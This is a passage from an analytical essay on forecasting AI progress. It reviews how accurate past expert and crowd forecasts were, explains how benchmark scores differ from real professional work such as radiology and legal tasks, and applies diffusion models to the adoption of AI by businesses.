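| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying down each column makes the outcomes about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', but this overstates the evidence for the experts because the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised every score. The evidence is therefore closer to the likelihood ratio for a single question, which is 3.7 for the olympiad.

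The experts had no such advantage across the full set of 38 questions, where the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions favored these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. A panel's median is therefore worth comparing with the plain trend, and a forecaster needs a reason to prefer the median where the two differ.

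In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the dates that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2016 and 2022 for 32 milestones with events up to 2023. The forecasts from the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 look impressive. Six milestones came earlier than the researchers' median dates and six came later, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander judged that it could.

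The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late, but none could have been late by 2023, because the earliest date in that survey was 2024. Eight of the nine arrived by a date to which the researchers had given less than a 10% chance. Well-judged intervals would have produced about three such surprises among the 32 milestones. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, machines had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. Another five came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, so they amount to one big surprise rather than five.

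Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. Someone who answered "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 would have moved their predicted date six years later. The typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later over that period, half as far as this habit would have moved it. Researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. Anyone using a repeated survey can compare its editions to see how far the predicted date has moved as time passed.

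### Forecasts made a year or two ahead

Near the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
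| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The near hit on FrontierMath is less remarkable than it looks. After the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who answered later had already seen more than half of the eventual rise. Cotra, however, answered a week before the announcement.

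On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in scores. Others thought developers would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny. Those respondents were predicting what developers would publish, so they could have been right even if the models were excellent at hacking.

S-curve reasoning was one reason the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Several respondents argued that scores had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon saturate at around 90%. Faulty questions probably don't explain why scores fell short, since Epoch AI cites error rates of 5% to 10% and found that 87% of the problems were solvable by at least one model. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast average scores above about 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's own background notes.

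The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. It listed revenue of $4.7 billion a year, but by the end of 2024 revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, and it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the miss.

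Forecasts for 2026 have been further off. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured one that long in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

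The panel's forecasts for hard programming problems went wrong even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. According to a comment under the article, 33% meant five of 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The panel still expected far too slow a rise, but the five years of progress it forecast amounted to only a handful of problems.

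Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. Second, Todd thought of progress in percentage points. At the bottom of a test's S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about the same gain in ability as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points next time will quickly fall behind.

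### Do the errors run one way?

Since 2022, most forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics have predicted slower progress than occurred. The largest error was about when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

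Some well-informed forecasters have overestimated progress. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. These overestimates all came from people who expected rapid progress in general. The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey also tended to expect rapid progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The accuracy of their benchmark forecasts may therefore be due partly to who chose to respond.

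Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, although forecasts about the use of AI are often said to expect too much too soon. Cotra predicted about $17 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by December 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists also underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, putting it at 4% when it was 5.7%. One exception is Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

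The clearest overestimates are public claims about jobs and workplaces. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September and marked four as missed. The four were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The list is weak evidence about forecasters in general because the site deliberately picks the loudest claims, and those with the earliest deadlines are the first to be settled and the most likely to be premature. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

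More careful forecasters did not make that mistake about the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. However, respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three.

The 2022 tournament gives better evidence that deployment can fall short of forecasts, though the evidence comes from climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The superforecasters, who had underestimated the pace of AI progress, overestimated the pace of these technologies, which depend on factories, subsidies and customers. Moving a panel's date earlier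 may be sensible for a benchmark or a skill that programs can check, but the superforecasters' record doesn't support doing so for a forecast that hospitals or law firms will change how they work.

Revisions can also reveal a bias. If forecasters make full use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The average rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. In 2026 the essay from Redwood Research raised its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One upward revision is a normal response to surprising news, but several in a row would suggest that a forecaster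 keeps reacting too little. The AI Futures Project's revisions don't show this pattern, since it moved its dates later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

### Using the forecasts

**Forecasters with a scored record should get more weight.** A bigger crowd isn't always more accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of forecasting programs with professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. The record should come from earlier questions, since anyone can find ten winners after the results are in. It should also cover similar questions over a similar period. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were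 about as accurate as those who expected them later, so one year of scores couldn't show which group was right about the date.

**Find out whether they share a source.** If each person's estimate of a date is typically off by σ years, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is typically off by:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of error (σ) of four years and their errors are unrelated, the average of ten forecasts is typically off by only 1.3 years. If everyone starts from the same chart and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, the average of ten is typically off by 3.6 years, and so is the average of a thousand. When Lifland and colleagues all moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027, they were reacting to the same METR estimate of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. If METR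 corrected that estimate, all the dates would move together. It is useful to ask of any panel which single number would change most of the forecasts if it were wrong.

Forecasters' reasons are worth reading because two people can give the same figure for incompatible reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some of its panelists attributed the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn back the investment. A fall in AI companies' share prices would support the first view and count against the second, even if both had led to the same forecast. Reasons also show whether someone checked the test's ceiling, used an up-to-date starting figure, or answered a different question from the one asked, as some did on Cybench.

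Forecast intervals should be wider than the ones people tend to give. Crowds can be well calibrated, meaning events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that this held overall for about one million questions and contracts on four platforms, but that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. AI seems to be harder to forecast than average. According to Alexander, crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all yes-or-no questions, but by 0.88 points on those about AI. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow.

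Forecasters can use a panel's past results to estimate how much to widen its intervals. Suppose a panel's median for parity is four years away, with a 90% interval of two to eight years, but only 60% of past outcomes fell inside its 90% intervals. On a bell curve, the middle 60% of outcomes span about half the width of the middle 90%, so the panel's interval should be about twice as wide. Because waiting times can't be negative, the interval is better widened on a logarithmic scale. Doubling its width on that scale turns a factor of two on either side of the median into a factor of four, which gives an interval of one to 16 years.

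## Checking test results against professional work

A panel can correctly forecast when machines will match professionals on a test and still mislead people about the job. Tests cover only some parts of a job, usually those that are easiest to describe and grade. To find out whether a good score carries over, a forecaster has to compare it with how well the same systems do the actual work.

### What a test leaves out

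In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats five differences that METR listed between its tasks and real software work. In METR's tasks, a program grades the result, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment doesn't change unless the system changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

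Test instructions define success, whereas a client who asks for a contract "in plain English" may discover what that means only by rejecting the first version. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on some of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved several that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

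Professionals also rely on knowledge that task descriptions leave out. METR compared its own engineers with the contractors it hires to establish how long tasks take, using problems from METR's software. Witkin reports that the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster. A machine that matches the contractors has matched capable newcomers, but an employer would usually compare it with someone who already knows the system.

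Feedback at work can come late or never. A mistranslated clause, for example, may take years to come to light. Other errors are found sooner. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

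Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the result, and checking it takes time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task at that success rate, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and redoes the work from scratch when it fails, the average time falls to just under two hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegating takes slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

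### Rare errors and consistency

An average score doesn't show how much each error costs. If a translator makes a $1,000 mistake in 5% of contracts, the expected loss is $50 per contract. If a machine makes a $20,000 mistake in only 1% of contracts, the expected loss is $200 per contract.

Small tests can't rule out rare, serious mistakes. If a machine handles 200 contracts without a serious mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 contracts without a serious mistake.

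Consistency matters too. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required the right answer on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

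Random errors alone could produce a drop of that size. A system with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get 86% of questions right five times in a row. At the same error rate, it would have a 22% chance of completing a job with 50 steps that all have to be right. These figures are only a guide, because real errors cluster on particular questions. Professionals also make mistakes, but they often notice and correct them, which a test that records only the first answer doesn't measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Google's test, so the result is more worrying for someone who reads scans than for someone who drafts contracts.

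### Comparing a score with the job

A forecaster with access to a workplace can check a benchmark directly:

1. List what the professionals did over a typical month and how long each activity took. Work out what share of that time the test covers.
2. Draw real jobs at random from the list, including awkward ones, and give the system the same files and background that the professionals had.
3. Have the usual client or supervisor decide whether to accept each result, without knowing who produced it. Record the time spent on checking and repairs.
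4. Repeat the exercise with several systems of different ability. If a rise on the benchmark goes with a similar rise in accepted jobs, the benchmark is a useful guide, even if its scores are much higher.
5. Return to a sample of accepted jobs months later and count the problems that nobody noticed at first.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. A constant gap between test results and professional work delays parity, but if the gap is growing, extending the benchmark's trend will give the wrong date.

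### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that a program cannot grade. Models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff judged useless, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models still improved on the design task. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This can be consistent with the staff's verdict, because a design may meet a minimum standard and still not be worth the time to run. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR had only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

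Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. One example is LMCA, Redwood Research's set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and a model rate each argument, and the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. METR (2026) also used LMCA to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another test measures how efficiently models design AI experiments, and scores on it began rising faster around the start of 2026.

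These results are good evidence that machines can improve at judgment, but weaker evidence for the 2028 date, which comes from extending a curve. LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, but a professional has to produce one.

Reports from inside the companies are mixed as well. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about their agents' research judgment. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

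### Nine hours on a test, 16 minutes at work

Naam compared time horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, so the benchmark horizons were roughly nine and six hours. The 12-minute figure mentioned earlier comes from another of Naam's charts.

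OpenAI's published success rates show how a figure like 16 minutes can arise. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through these rates at the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is much less certain because it depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band.

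One of the three objections Naam's essay answers is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam converted into time horizons, might be the wrong measure. The nine-hour figure comes from that conversion and was not measured directly. But in April METR measured an 80% time horizon of three hours, which is 11 times the 16-minute figure, so using the index can account for only part of the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This would affect claims about the best AI anywhere, but it would affect the ratios of 33 and 41 much less, because Naam matched each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models.

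The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise OpenAI's two success rates to about 58% and 44%, and the 80% time horizon to roughly 44 minutes. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

The two sources may also measure hours differently, which could explain part of the gap. METR times contractors who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take. If that person is a researcher who knows the code and works 5 to 18 times faster than a newcomer, accounting for that difference alone would cut the gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is far too little to explain the gap.

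The two explanations affect a forecast of parity differently. Professionals can't do impossible tasks either, so a fair comparison should leave those tasks out. Knowing the code is part of being a professional, so if that knowledge explains the gap, the benchmark overstates how close the machine is to parity.

Naam also concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, but this depends heavily on measuring at 80% success. In March, OpenAI's success rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation puts the 50% time horizon at about 51 minutes and the 80% time horizon at 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had risen to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had risen only to 16 minutes. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than either, but a forecaster who used the 50% horizon would see a modest slowdown rather than a huge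 one.

Neither calculation can distinguish improvements in agents from changes in the tasks researchers give them. Researchers may delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which lowers the success rate, or learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which raises it. OpenAI gives this warning about its own figures. Success depends as much on the type of task as on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

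### Studies built from paid work

Outsiders can't usually see company records, so some researchers build tests from work that people were paid for. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied solutions. For a subset of 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

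In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because this measure counts ties as well as wins, a machine as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%. GPT-5.4 is well above that, but the tasks come with a full brief and end with a single submission, so they leave out most of the difficulties described above.

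The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of about 29. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

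The two studies came out a month apart, with results of nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, an expert picks which of two documents they prefer. The Remote Labor Index requires a complete set of usable files, often including video or three-dimensional models, and one corrupted file can make a project fail. It also excludes work that depends on talking to the client, so it is easier than freelancing in that respect. Its first scores are now more than a year old and are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

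Such low scores can change quickly. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks on Harvey LAB, a benchmark meant to resemble the work of a law firm, in March 2026, when it scored 83% on GDPval. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of the Harvey LAB tasks. In March, a forecaster who looked only at GDPval would have thought that parity in legal work had arrived. Harvey LAB alone would have given the forecaster no trend to extend, because the score was still zero.

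### The radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

Machines quickly matched professionals on some tests. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of a small group of radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, according to Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Most of these products look for one kind of problem in one kind of image. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals whose scans were not in the training data.

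General-purpose models started further behind. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a September 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees. Developers have had another year to improve the models since then.

Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's prediction in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his prediction had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis.

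Radiologists spend less of their time analyzing images than outsiders tend to think. One study that Mousa cites found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on things like supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI halved the time for reading images and nothing else changed, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, and 22% more scans would fill the day again. Slow uptake by hospitals also protected jobs, but even without it, an AI that read images perfectly would not have replaced the whole occupation.

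The best evidence of what AI can do in radiology comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Kristina Lång's team randomly assigned each woman either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Results from January 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial is strong evidence that AI can do part of a radiologist's work, but it doesn't show that AI can screen alone, because a radiologist still read every scan.

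### Ranking the evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence that machines have matched a profession looks like this:

| Evidence | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A single test score | 96–98% on Humanity's First Exam | Whether the system can repeat it |
| Repeated runs on varied questions | The 86% on the same test | Whether the questions resemble the job |
| Blind comparison with professionals' work | GDPval | How the system copes without a full brief |
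| Whole paid projects | Remote Labor Index | Changing instructions and later problems |
| Records of real use | OpenAI's success rates | Whether people delegate only suitable tasks |
| A controlled trial in real work | MASAI | Whether the result applies to newer systems and other workplaces |

The order assumes that the studies are equally well run. A large blind comparison is better evidence than a trial with a handful of people. To test parity, a trial would have to assign real jobs at random to professionals or to machines working alone. MASAI and most other trials compare professionals with and without AI, which shows whether the machine is useful but not whether it matches a professional.

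Trials rank highest partly because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own software projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

By the time METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. In February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more, and the missing tasks probably made the benefit look too small. A forecaster can give the same systems a cheaper test during such a trial to learn how much a system with a given score helps in real work, and then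 use the cheaper test to track newer systems until someone runs another trial.

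## Judging how far adoption has gone

The programmers who refused to join METR's second experiment had adopted AI before anyone had shown how much it helped. Adoption follows a separate curve from ability, and its ceiling is the number of people or firms that will ever use the technology. A forecaster who confuses the two curves may think that machines are far below professional level because few firms use them, or that they have reached it because most firms do.

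### Adopting alone or by imitation

The best-known model of adoption comes from marketing. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers already have it. The formula is:

F' = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, (1 − F) is the share who have not, and F' is how fast F grows. The number p measures how readily people buy on their own, and q measures how strongly they imitate other buyers.

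*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives an example with 100,000 eventual buyers, a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.2. The formula then gives these yearly rates of purchase:

| Share who have bought | Buying on their own | Imitating others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,800 | 1,900 |

Sales peak after 14.3 years, when 47.5% of the eventual buyers have bought. If p were zero, the formula would be the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1, but nobody would ever make the first purchase. Real products usually spread faster than this one. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* puts the average q between 0.38 and 0.53, and if q were 0.4, sales would peak after nine years.

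Bass applied the model to past sales of 11 household products, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. That doesn't prove that buyers imitate one another, because sales can also rise and then fall without imitation if the price falls steadily and most people are willing to pay a middling amount. The cost of using AI has dropped fast, so a q fitted to AI adoption may partly measure price cuts.

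### Replacing an older technology

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, modelled how a new technology takes over from an old one. If f is the new technology's share of use, the old one has 1 − f, and the ratio between them grows exponentially:

f / (1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

Here k is the growth rate and t₀ is the moment when the two have equal shares. This is again a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.

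Suppose machines translate one contract for every 16 that people translate, and the ratio doubles every year. After four years the ratio is one to one, and after eight it is 16 to one, so machines do 94% of the work.

Fisher and Pry found that the formula fitted many kinds of substitution very well. But a collection of substitutions is likely to leave out new technologies that gained a small share and never grew further, so the good fit is weak evidence that a substitution now at 6% will continue until the new technology has replaced the old one.

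### Why 100% is not a known ceiling

Expressing adoption as a percentage seems to settle the ceiling, but some of the people or tasks in the total may never be open to the new technology. Suppose clients insist on a human translator for 30% of contracts. Machines can then take at most 70%, and the formula applies only to that part:

| Years from now | Machine share, ceiling 100% | Machine share, ceiling 70% |
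|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 42% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |

For the first two years, the difference is small enough for a survey to miss.

An adoption total also doesn't show how much each adopter uses the technology. A law firm where one person asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that has stopped hiring translators. Light use can reach nearly everyone while replacement of human work has barely begun, and the two may have different ceilings.

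### Estimates that move with the data

The alternative is to estimate the ceiling from the adoption data. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that when researchers do this with the Bass model, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last date in the data.

They refitted the model to 12 innovations as later observations came in. On average, with each 10% rise in the number of adopters, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and p by 15%, while q fell by 10%. If that pattern held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40% and q would fall by more than half. The ceiling and q move in opposite directions because a fit with too low a ceiling needs a high q, meaning strong imitation, to match the steep rise in adoption.

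Van den Bulte and Lilien found drift of about the same size in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model can't be the only cause. In realistic conditions, the fit could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations or adoption was further from its ceiling. For six innovations, more flexible models with extra parameters drifted more.

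*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later study, found that the direction of the drift depends on the shape of the curve. When adoption had a longer tail of latecomers than the Bass model allows, estimates of q rose as data came in. Raising every estimated ceiling by a fixed percentage therefore wouldn't reliably correct for the drift.

The fit to iPhone sales in *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* seems to show the usual bias. The data cover 35 quarters, up to early 2016, and the fitted curve puts the sales peak at 35.8 quarters, just after the last reading. It puts eventual total sales at 2.08 billion phones, but Apple announced in 2025 that it had shipped three billion. The data also don't suit the model, because Bass modelled first purchases and many iPhone buyers are replacing an old phone.

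### Solar power, levelling off every year

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes solar power projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites A. E. Hoekstra's comparison of successive editions with what countries actually built. Year after year, the agency projected that additions of solar capacity would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing.

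Annual additions are the slope of the adoption curve, so projecting level additions means assuming that the curve is at its inflection point now. If additions are still growing, the projection soon falls far too low. A country that adds 10 gigawatts this year will add another 100 over the next ten years if additions stay level, but about 416 if they grow 25% a year.

The reply to this criticism is that the projections were scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario works out what would happen under stated assumptions, such as governments keeping to the policies they have already announced. If governments then introduce more generous policies, the outcome doesn't refute the scenario. This defence is fair for any one edition but less convincing for a long run of them, because by then it was clear that the assumptions kept erring in the same direction. A good test would be to run the agency's model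 with the policies governments actually adopted and see whether additions still levelled off. Anyone who uses a scenario as a forecast also has to estimate how likely its assumptions are, because the scenario doesn't include that estimate.

### How many businesses use AI?

About 25.0% of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so if the ceiling is 100%, adoption is well short of that point. If only half of all businesses have work that AI could help with, the ceiling is 50% and adoption has already reached the inflection point.

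Counting workers instead of firms changes the picture more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from the end of 2025:

| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers employed at firms that used AI | 78% |

A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% could therefore have placed the same economy early in its rise, near the midpoint or well past it. All three figures can be right. For example, an economy might have nine firms with five employees each and one with 160. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 39% of workers use it, and 78% work for a firm that has adopted it. The American economy is similarly lopsided, with 0.9% of firms employing 56% of workers.

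Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the Census Bureau's survey, and the share rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census Bureau may count only substantial use, while senior executives, who supplied the 78% figure, may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

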